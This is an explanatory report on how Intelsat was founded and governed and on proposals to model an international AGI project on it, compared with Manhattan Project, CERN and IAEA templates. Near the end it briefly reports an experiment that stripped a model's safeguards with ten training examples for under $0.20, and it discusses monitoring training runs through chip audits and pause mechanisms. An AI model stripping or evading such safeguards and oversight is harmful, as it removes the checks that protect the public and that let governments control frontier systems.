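# Intelsat as a template for an international AGI project, and the use of historical precedents in AGI governance

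## How Intelsat was founded and governed

Intelsat was the consortium that built the first global communications satellite network. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought suggest it as one model worth considering if several governments decide to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. AGI here means AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

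Intelsat, short for the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and ran satellites that carried telephone calls, data and television between countries. It began in 1964 as an intergovernmental body and became a private company in 2001. Members put up capital and paid for the capacity they used. In exchange they got service, a return on their investment and access to technical information. In the early years, countries expected to use the system heavily had more votes. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the network for roughly the first fifteen years, and manufacturers built the satellites under contract.

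### Why the United States wanted a shared system

In the spring of 1961 the US was losing the space race. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, and on 12 April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Two days later President Kennedy asked aides what the country could do to win. Vice President Lyndon Johnson replied with a report recommending a Moon landing and a global communications satellite system, and Kennedy announced both to Congress on 25 May. People often forget the satellite plan, as Cochetti (2024) points out, but it was probably more likely to succeed, because the US trailed in crewed flight but led in communications satellites. It had launched the first one in 1958, seven years before the Soviet Union launched its own.

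Kennedy's officials also wanted influence in the developing world. According to Forethought, they hoped to keep developing countries out of the communist camp, spread American culture and draw those countries' economies away from the former colonial powers. Some of the colonial ties were built into the cable network. Joseph Pelton, a former COMSAT and Intelsat official, recalls in Quest's *Commercial Space* (2025) that cable traffic between South America and Africa had to pass through North America and Europe until satellites linked the two continents directly.

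AT&T owned most domestic telephone service in the US and handled almost all international calls that started there. In the summer of 1960, it told the Federal Communications Commission that it planned its own global satellite system. Letting it go ahead would probably have been the fastest way to get an international network. But AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which drift across the sky as seen from the ground, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations. Three geosynchronous satellites, which orbit nearly 36,000 kilometres up and keep pace with the Earth's rotation, can cover most of the globe, and their ground stations can be simple. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, since most telephone traffic ran between the US and Europe. Officials disliked the idea of a monopoly, and the State Department did not want a company bargaining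 with foreign governments over something so political.

The historian Hugh Slotten, in *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, gives a similar account of the commercial alternative, in which private companies would likely have built separate systems for the profitable routes. Slotten takes a fairly kind view of American intentions. The historian Asif Siddiqi (2025) finds it too kind in *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, a review of Slotten's book. He suggests that the same events could be read as a "cynical game" in which the US offered postcolonial states small concessions to secure decades of dominance. The two disagree more about whether the US was sincere than about what happened. On either reading, the US wanted both many members and firm control, and the voting rules it obtained in 1964 closely fit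 those aims.

### COMSAT

The administration spent much of 1961 arguing over who should own the system. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could run the diplomacy, and the Justice Department wanted it because it was concerned about monopoly. In the Senate, Estes Kefauver pressed for a government body and Robert Kerr for one led by the telecommunications companies. Kennedy's compromise passed only after a filibuster.

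That compromise, the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962, created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a public mandate to set up a global system together with other countries. Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the public held the other half. Six of its fifteen directors represented the carriers, six represented the public, and the President appointed three. COMSAT raised $200 million when it sold stock in June 1964, and investors asked for more shares than it had to sell, so a lack of money did not force the US to look for partners.

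### The interim agreements of 1964

Within a month of the Act, US officials had decided to keep the United Nations and the developing countries out of the founding negotiations. They expected the Soviet Union to stall in the UN and developing countries to insist on one vote per country. COMSAT also wanted to negotiate with the Europeans one at a time, but they refused, and 22 European governments negotiated as a bloc. The US responded by bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

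American officials wrote in an internal position paper of February 1964 that US bargaining power was possibly "at its peak" in the early years, while the country had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. They expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organization in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim one. The paper is among the declassified documents in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*. The eventual deal was much like the one they expected. The US got quick agreements on favourable terms but had to renegotiate them within a few years.

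Two other episodes in the US State Department documents show how narrow the founding circle was. The Pentagon wanted to use about half of the commercial system's capacity, but European negotiators dismissed this as a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join on those terms. Militaries later built separate systems. When Soviet delegates met the Americans in Geneva in June 1964, they objected to a US majority based on telephone traffic. The State Department's legal adviser had recommended meeting then, reasoning that talks with the Europeans would be advanced enough to minimize the risks of Soviet participation.

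The interim agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964. Their full text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed the main treaty. Each government, or a telecommunications body it chose, signed a companion agreement on money and operations, which COMSAT signed for the US and the Postmaster General for Britain. Each signatory had a percentage quota that set its share of costs and ownership and its number of votes. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, could join later.

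Contracts went to the bidder with the best combination of quality, price and timing. COMSAT and the governing committee tried to spread work in proportion to members' quotas only when bids were comparable. Members could use inventions from Intelsat contracts royalty-free, but only in Intelsat's own system, and the right did not cover rockets. This was narrower than the free access to all inventions and data that Forethought describes.

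The founding quotas were as follows.

| Signatory | Quota (% of votes) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Other Western European states (12) | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Forethought puts the US share at 60.1%, which appears to be a slip; Siddiqi also gives 61%. The difference affects whether the US could have lost its majority. Quotas shrank proportionally as new members joined, but newcomers could hold at most 17% in total, leaving the founders with at least 83%. Starting from 61.0%, the US share could fall no lower than about 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83), close to the floor of 50.5% that Forethought reports. Starting from 60.1%, the minimum would have been 49.9%, just short of a majority.

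Slotten (2015) reports in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* that British officials took the International Monetary Fund, which uses weighted voting to give richer members more votes, as their model for the satellite system. Slotten adds that Western Europe gained more from weighted voting than most of the world did. So the European negotiators had their own reasons to avoid one vote per country, although they complained about American control.

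An Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed the system, with COMSAT as manager. The committee had to seek unanimity first and usually reached it. Failing that, routine business needed only a simple majority of votes cast, which the US had by itself, although other members holding at least 8.5 votes had to be present. Fourteen kinds of decision required a supermajority, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5. The US had 61 votes, so these decisions needed at least 73.5. The other members had 39 votes combined, so none of these decisions could pass without the US.

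To approve a launch for the first global system, the US needed 12.5 votes beyond its own. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5, so the other four had to come from Western Europe. Britain, France or West Germany could each supply them alone, and Italy and Switzerland could do so together. If all of Western Europe refused, the launch would stall. But after sixty days without a decision, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes beyond those of the US, so the launch could go ahead over European objections with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan.

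The sixty-day rule applied only to the choice of satellite for basic global coverage, and to the budgets, contracts and launches needed for that coverage and for the experimental satellites before it. A united Western Europe could still block the other decisions on the list under the founding quotas. The three-country route stopped working once newcomers took any share. The founding members' quotas shrank while the threshold stayed at 8.5, so Canada, Australia and Japan together fell just below it and the US needed one more partner.

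In Quest, Pelton describes a dispute within the committee. NASA wanted a modestly upgraded satellite to relay communications for its crewed flights and offered to pay for it. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. After a heated discussion, the committee agreed to build the upgraded satellite first.

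Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, was launched into geosynchronous orbit on 6 April 1965. It could carry 240 telephone circuits, when transatlantic cables carried about 70 at most. The signatories had hoped for global coverage in late 1967, but Intelsat achieved it in 1969, in time for the broadcast of the Moon landing. More than 60 countries had joined by the end of the 1960s, according to the University of Otago. The annual charge for a voice circuit fell from $64,000 at the start to about $10,000 in the early 1980s, not adjusted for inflation.

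### The definitive agreements of 1973

Under the 1964 treaty, the committee had to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and the US then had to call a conference. The signatories aimed to have the new agreements in force by 1 January 1970. Negotiations opened in February 1969 and lasted more than two years. A compromise proposal from Japan and Australia helped them progress, but the definitive agreements took effect only on 12 February 1973. The interim rules applied until then, which suited the US because it had wanted to keep them for as long as its technological lead lasted.

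The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) reproduces the new treaty, which divided authority among three voting bodies:

- The Assembly of Parties brought together the member governments to consider general policy and long-term aims. Each had one vote, and matters of substance needed two-thirds of those present and voting.
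- The Meeting of Signatories brought together the telecommunications bodies that had invested in the system. It also worked by one vote each and two-thirds on substance, although Forethought describes its voting as weighted.
- The Board of Governors, with about twenty seats for the larger investors and up to five for regional groups of smaller ones, ran the system. Votes there followed usage, and no Governor could cast more than 40% of the total.

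The Board could decide a substantive question with the support of either at least four Governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the Governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The US Governor, with 40% of the votes, could single-handedly block a proposal under the first rule but not under the second. The US had therefore lost its guaranteed veto on the Board and now needed at least three other Governors to join it in stopping a measure.

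COMSAT gradually lost its position as well, staying on under a management contract for another six years, until early 1979. The rule of a single global system was also loosened. A member that wanted its own international satellites now had to consult the Assembly, partly to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but the Assembly could only make recommendations.

### Competition and privatization

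The Soviet Union set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's serious competition came from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones such as Europe's Eutelsat in the 1980s, and then private companies and fibre-optic cables. *Telecommunications* (Hecker, 2005), testimony to Congress for the US Government Accountability Office, traces this growth in competition. In 1984 President Reagan determined that competing international systems were in the national interest, and in 1988 PanAmSat became the first private company to start launching satellites for its own global network.

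The newcomers complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Many of its owners were state telephone companies, which in many countries also decided which satellite operators could enter the market. Intelsat's managers complained mainly that an intergovernmental body made business decisions too slowly. Its rules against price discrimination also meant that when competition forced prices down in rich countries, Intelsat had to cut them in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged far more. With the Cold War over, the US had much less reason to support the arrangement.

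Intelsat had 132 member governments by 1994, according to the White House. In 1999 it announced that it would become a private corporation, and in 2000 Congress passed a law pressing it to do so. On 18 July 2001 it transferred nearly all its assets to a new company, Intelsat, Ltd., and the former signatories received shares in proportion to their investment. A small intergovernmental body remained to oversee the company's public service obligations. Four private investors bought the company in January 2005. After further changes of ownership and a bankruptcy, the Luxembourg operator SES, a longtime competitor, acquired it on 17 July 2025.

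### Three other institutions

Three better-known institutions also serve as templates in debates about AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory near Geneva, founded in 1954, where member states jointly fund and run particle physics experiments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons.

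## The case for an Intelsat for AGI

Forethought suggests Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project, instead of the usual models, the Manhattan Project and CERN. Most uses of AGI are likely to be commercial rather than military or scientific, so a consortium that sold a service and paid its investors a return is a closer match. In notes to a podcast on the subject, Forethought says this approach treats AGI as commercial infrastructure "rather than a weapon or science project".

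MacAskill and Hadshar do not argue that governments should build AGI together, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the other two. They also leave open whether anyone should centralize AGI development, and accept that their proposal is moot if centralization is both undesirable and avoidable.

### Five lessons from Intelsat

The most basic lesson of Intelsat is that such a project is possible. Communications satellites were mainly commercial but also mattered strategically, and several governments still built a network together. Intelsat covered the globe within five years and kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. According to Forethought, the US shared the system because of its strategic importance. An AGI project would probably demand more of governments. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how treaties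 restricting AI might end, warns that a global development project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination. If the project succeeded, it could also become powerful compared with any single member state.

Sharing a technology can benefit the leading country as well as its allies. The US could have built the satellite network alone, and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before other countries signed the 1964 agreements. But the US wanted a propaganda victory, and imposing a system on other countries would have undermined that. It also needed those countries to build ground stations or allow them on their soil. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realized they lacked the technology, so they settled for access to the American system and a say in running it. Forethought expects a similar exchange over AGI. The US would gain allied talent and resources, more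 influence over AI elsewhere and greater legitimacy, while its allies would gain access to the technology and some control over it.

Weighted voting with supermajorities can give US allies influence without ending US control. Intelsat's 1964 rules did this, though the weights favoured the US. They were based on telephone traffic, including domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the US share because calls to and from Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico counted.

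Hadshar later compared voting rules more widely in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough review that took about 20 hours and relied heavily on conversations with language models. About a fifth of the postwar organizations in one dataset used weighted voting. Weighted voting makes powerful states more willing to join, but it puts weaker ones at risk of exploitation and members comply less. Hadshar tentatively thinks that Western allies would accept it, since Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with roughly 3% and 1% of the votes. Hadshar acknowledges, however, that states may tolerate unequal votes more in a bank than elsewhere.

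A small group and interim terms make agreement faster. Two years passed between the Communications Satellite Act and the signing of the interim agreements. The US was in a hurry, partly because of the space race and AT&T's plans, and partly because plans to expand undersea cable capacity greatly by 1966 threatened to make satellites unprofitable. The government therefore pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites where either would work.

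Forethought thinks speed matters because AGI may be only a few years away and a worse arrangement might otherwise come first. A small group could also share sensitive technology more easily under export controls. But leaving out China could worsen the race to build AGI and raise the risk of war. As a compromise, Forethought proposes starting with a few founders who have full access to the technology, then offering others a more limited membership.

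Interim terms worked in 1964 because the US cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and everyone expected its lead to shrink. Forethought notes that the US might be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its lead in AI grew instead.

Founding an international body is also a chance to steer the technology. The US government used Intelsat to get geosynchronous satellites instead of AT&T's medium-altitude ones. An international AGI project could similarly favour safe and useful kinds of AI through funding, guaranteed purchases and bans.

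In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill worries most about AI that can automate AI research, because progress could then accelerate too fast for people to respond. He would give an international AGI project a monopoly only on training runs that are both very large and aimed at that ability or at other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build everything else. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage AI that helps with forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and negotiation.

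Only a handful of companies could afford training runs this large, so MacAskill thinks inspectors could watch those companies closely. Inspectors could test a model's abilities at intervals during training, or work inside the company. Penalties might include a ban on further training or even prison. He compares the rule to laws against fraud, which work without a precise list of every forbidden act. He also sees a serious weakness in the rule, which is that someone might retrain a permitted model to do what the rules forbid.

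### How AGI differs from satellites

MacAskill and Hadshar discuss four differences between Intelsat and an AGI project that could weaken the lessons they draw. They think two make an agreement easier and two make it harder.

**Size of the benefits.** Forethought cites estimates of about $23 billion for the satellite communications market and more than $600 billion for the AI market. AGI could be worth far more, since by definition it could do nearly all cognitive work. Even a small share would be worth a great deal, so allies might accept one on terms that favour the US. The size of the benefits also makes it more important to share them widely. Forethought worries that members could come to dominate non-members, including nuclear-armed ones, and that one government agency could come to dominate everyone else in its own country.

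**Military uses.** AGI could improve intelligence analysis, cyberattacks, drone control and weapons research, so the US may not want to share it. American arms-export rules already made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite systems. Forethought replies that a project could limit membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or give only founders full access. AI might also help verify that nobody was using shared models for military purposes, and states might be more willing to share if defensive uses came before offensive ones. Limiting membership is the most dependable of these answers, but it departs from Intelsat's open membership.

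Governments were more involved in early satellite communications than they are in AGI. The US military and NASA developed much of the early satellite technology, the US government controlled the rockets, and governments had treated communications networks as strategic assets for at least half a century. Private companies lead AGI development and own almost all of the specialized chips. Forethought expects governments to become more involved as costs, energy needs, military interest and safety concerns grow, but does not know whether this will happen soon enough. It suggests that governments would need to hire experts quickly. This reply is weaker than the others because it depends on a change that has yet to happen.

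For satellites, the US needed radio frequencies and ground stations from other countries but little of their technology. For AI, it needs advanced chips from TSMC in Taiwan and the machines for making them from ASML in the Netherlands. Allies therefore have more to bargain with, and the US has more to gain from a deal. Forethought recognizes that this could also slow the talks. The 1964 negotiations went quickly partly because the Europeans had so little leverage.

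One reader of the essay also objected online that involving several countries would make it hard or even impossible to prevent the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Hadshar replied that some spread could be good because it would keep power from concentrating, and that the project could limit the rest by restricting membership, requiring strong security from contractors and member governments, and sharing less than Intelsat did. Hadshar also relayed MacAskill's point that countries inside the project would have less reason to build advanced AI themselves and perhaps release it openly.

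These measures would reduce leaks but could not rule them out. MacAskill lists weaker information security as a possible drawback compared with a project run by the US government alone, but he thinks government involvement could make security better than it is at private companies.

### MacAskill's 2026 design

The 2025 essay left membership, voting shares and enforcement for later work. MacAskill proposed answers in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He calls the proposed organization "Intelsat for AGI" and expects many of the details to be wrong, but he wants a plan ready in case a sudden political change makes governments want one. He writes that he does not currently plan to take the work further. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces his paper and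 its companions, applies the same caveat to most of the series.

The design gives other countries real influence over a few important decisions and lets the US make the rest. MacAskill expects most of the benefit to come from the project having a monopoly on AGI development, at least for a while, and from it acting as a check on any leading country that might become a dictatorship. A monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it.

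He compares the idea with three alternatives. A project run by the US government alone would be less bureaucratic but put fewer limits on American power. Regulated private companies would spread power more widely and perhaps innovate more, but could race each other. A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but he considers it less feasible. He tentatively prefers the international project, though he has become more hesitant since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI research done by AI will speed progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what people intend.

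The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which play essential roles in the chip industry. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make China more likely to join later. He assumes the US would reject China as a founder. He admits the list is unjust to most of the world's population.

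The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half according to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals to help pay for successive training runs. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies and individuals would get none.

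A simple majority of votes would settle most questions, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include which company develops AGI, what values and limits its developers build into it, when to deploy a model, and any amendment to the treaty.

The terms would be interim, as Intelsat's were in 1964. Permanent terms would have to follow within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft defines AGI more strictly than the 2025 essay does, since the system must also do the work more cheaply than humans. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when someone had built it.

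**Development.** The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worth it for a large lead and the freedom to pause that comes with it.

In the summary of his proposal, members would ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is less strict and would let members use more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train a model if the project approved and they accepted checks that the model would not meaningfully automate AI research.

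As a safeguard against the US, only half of the computing power would be there, with the rest in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres if the US tried to seize them. MacAskill doubts that the US would agree to this. As a milder alternative, each founding country could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

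The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that anyone would need to run it. Each founder would hold a part, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt the whole. Existing cryptography can split a secret this way, but a data centre would normally have to decrypt the weights to use the model. The protection would therefore be weakest while the model was running, when a government that controlled the building could try to copy the weights.

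Non-member countries would be in good standing if they stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. Besides their share of the equity, they would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose AI-related trade. MacAskill intends this to discourage theft and racing, but the project itself would judge who was in good standing.

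| | Borrowed from Intelsat | New in the 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A few founders, with others joining later | Company shareholders; founders chosen partly for their role in chip supply |
| Voting | A US majority, with supermajorities for major decisions | Separate consent of two-thirds of founders |
| Terms | Interim agreement, then renegotiation | A deadline tied to the arrival of AGI |
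| Development | Contracts with private companies | Limits on frontier training outside the project |
| Security | Nothing comparable | Kill switches and divided model weights |
| Non-members | Nothing comparable | Equity, access to models and promises about sovereignty |

### How much control the US would have

These voting calculations follow from Forethought's figures but are not its own. The nine founders would together hold 67% of the equity (52% for the US and 15% for the others), just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. If every share carried a vote, they could pass one without anyone else. The US would need about 14.7 percentage points beyond its own 52, either from nearly all the other founders' shares or from countries that joined later. The other members could not pass anything without the US, since they would hold only 48% between them.

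But shares bought by companies and individuals carry no vote. If they bought the entire 23%, only the other 77% would count, and the US would hold 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The same would be true at the outset, before the project had sold any of the 23%. The US would fall below two-thirds once other countries had bought more than one percentage point, because 52/78 is exactly two-thirds.

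The US could keep that power for longer if the 10% for countries in good standing did not count either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would not vote. Without that 10%, the US would start with 52/67, or 77.6%, of the vote. Other countries would then have to buy more than 11 points to bring the US share below two-thirds.

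In either case, the second requirement would restrain the US. Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so the US would need five other founders to agree. Even the Five Eyes voting together would be one country short, and any four founders could block a decision. The World Bank's lending arm for the poorest countries has a similar double test. Amendments there need three-fifths of the members holding four-fifths of the votes, according to Forethought.

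The draft treaty, however, omits the requirement for the founders' consent. It requires only two-thirds of the votes on major decisions, so in the cases above the US could amend the treaty by itself. This looks like an oversight, because MacAskill includes the requirement everywhere else he describes the voting rules, but the omission removes the main legal check on US power. Intelsat's 1964 rule was a stronger check, because the US always needed a partner for major decisions, however large its share.

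### Why governments might agree

MacAskill thinks the US could gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips from an international project. Some American researchers might also prefer it to a project that their own government controlled. Allies could put pressure on the US by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. Allies would have reason to join because a US project without them could leave them with little control over AGI or its benefits.

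Forethought acknowledges that many of these threats look unlikely today. MacAskill thinks they would become more plausible if leaders expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, which would make an international project less likely.

In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for stronger controls on advanced AI, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). They proposed exploring an international body that would set standards, help to verify compliance and convene states when AI reached certain capabilities. Unlike an Intelsat for AGI, this body would not build AGI.

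## The rival templates: Manhattan Project, CERN, IAEA and open investment

An Intelsat for AGI competes with three other ways of building AGI. The US government could run a secret national project like the Manhattan Project, several governments could share a public laboratory like CERN, or companies could build AGI with shareholders from around the world, an arrangement known as open global investment (OGI). An agency like the IAEA, which people often list alongside these, would inspect AI projects and set standards for them instead of building AI, so it could oversee any of these projects.

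Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, similarly separate the two jobs. They list eight things an international body might do about AI, from supporting safety research to monitoring compliance, and divide them among four possible institutions. They expect monitoring, and control over inputs such as chips, to help manage rivalry between states, but say only that building frontier AI together might help.

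### The Manhattan Project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a similar project earlier that year in the essay *Situational Awareness*. Both would have the Manhattan Project's central control, public funding and secrecy.

The best argument for such a project is security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A single project could also gather the country's chips and researchers in one place. That might get the US to AGI before China, and it would end the race between American companies.

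The US government might not have to nationalize any companies. Under the Defense Production Act, it can require companies to accept defence contracts and direct the supply of scarce materials. If it took most of the advanced chips this way, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether it could go that far without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He directed the Department of Energy to build a platform for scientific research using the department's supercomputers and data. This is much less than a government takeover of AGI development, and companies still build the leading American models.

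Critics of an AGI Manhattan Project worry most that it would concentrate power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice president. AGI could automate policing, propaganda and intelligence work, so an AGI project with so little oversight could make a coup easier. It would also shut out the roughly 96% of people who live outside the US, and Bostrom thinks it would give rival powers more reason to build their own AGI than a company they could invest in would.

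Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should centralize development, but warns that a careless project could harm national security more than the status quo. The proposed safeguards include a board of technical experts, which Congress would empower to refuse new training runs, and a way for staff to trigger an emergency pause. The project's leaders would also have to stay willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if they found they could not do it safely.

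These measures would help more against accidents than against abuse of power, since the board would still be part of the government it was meant to restrain. A project whose main justification was beating China would also be hard to pause.

### CERN

CERN lets its members share equipment that few of them could afford alone. People who call for a "CERN for AI" may mean a laboratory that builds frontier models, a centre for safety research, or shared data centres. Europe has made some progress on the laboratory and the data centres.

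**Frontier models.** On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that combines public computing power with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that it will be a non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

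The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, made the case for a laboratory like this in *Frontier AI initiative*. It was writing about a plan by France, Germany and the Commission, due to launch in early 2026, that looks like EFAI's forerunner. It argues that Europe needs its own models because American or Chinese suppliers could cut off service, raise prices or steal data, and that a non-profit could try unusual research that companies under pressure to release products would skip. It cites CERN, which has 24 member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities, as a precedent for sharing resources.

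Money may be the laboratory's biggest problem. The think tank cites estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year, and that from 2027 only organizations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one. EFAI's private pledges come to €160 million a year. Even with the public computing time it will also receive, the laboratory will probably have to find cheaper methods instead of matching the leading companies' spending. Its reported plans fit that approach. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* says the early priorities also include robotics-related "physical AI" and world models, which are AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

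Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would give leading researchers the computing power and advanced models they need to study how to make AI safer. Safety research is easier to share than frontier development because members would have less reason to keep the results from each other. But Ho and colleagues warn that companies might not give the project enough access to their models, and that it could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. They suggest working in parallel with industry, which would help only if the companies cooperated.

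In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would mobilize €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the plan "akin to a CERN for AI", as quoted in European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. The plan would give scientists and smaller companies computing power that only the largest companies can now afford.

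By the time the EU invited bids on 30 July 2026, the plan had grown to as many as seven sites. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) gives the budget as up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. But Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. In October the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December because nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Industry would lead the gigafactories, so they resemble CERN more in their shared use than in their ownership.

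The EU also has a looser scheme called RAISE, a virtual institute that pools resources for scientists who use AI. *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to pledge support in October 2026. Supporters can pledge models, computing power, data or training.

Bostrom's objections apply mainly to a CERN that tries to build AGI. Governments would have to pay for it and negotiate its founding, and it might work more slowly than a company. Security is a bigger concern. Particle physicists have little reason to hide their results, but an AGI laboratory would need to protect its models from theft while employing people from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. The think tank also sees espionage as a risk and recommends strong security and fewer decisions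 by consensus.

Bostrom grants that a CERN for AGI could be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to other great powers. But the laboratory would not stop anyone else from building AGI. To prevent that, governments would need to sign a separate agreement to give up their own projects and restrain their companies, which Bostrom thinks is unlikely at present.

### The IAEA

OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect and audit the largest projects. Ho and colleagues proposed a similar body that year, which would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. They also used civil aviation and the fight against money laundering as precedents, where international bodies set standards.

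The main argument for an agency is that AI developed in one country can harm people in others, and national rules cannot prevent this. Governments may also hesitate to regulate their own companies if they fear falling behind. An agency that checked everyone could reassure them that their rivals were following the same rules.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a system in which national regulators would require companies to report large training runs and test the resulting models. An international agency would check that the national rules were good enough, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. The import rule borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have given up nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian technology.

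Software is hard to inspect because anyone can copy a model and a copy takes up almost no space. Belfield replies that inspectors can watch the chips. A frontier training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of them and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Few companies make the chips or the machines used to make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while sensitive nuclear goods under export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

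Auditors could also send mathematical puzzles to chips chosen at random. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the work it was doing.

This would catch large training runs but do little about models that people already have. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. People can run compressed versions of freely available models on ordinary computers. Smuggling is also a problem. American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

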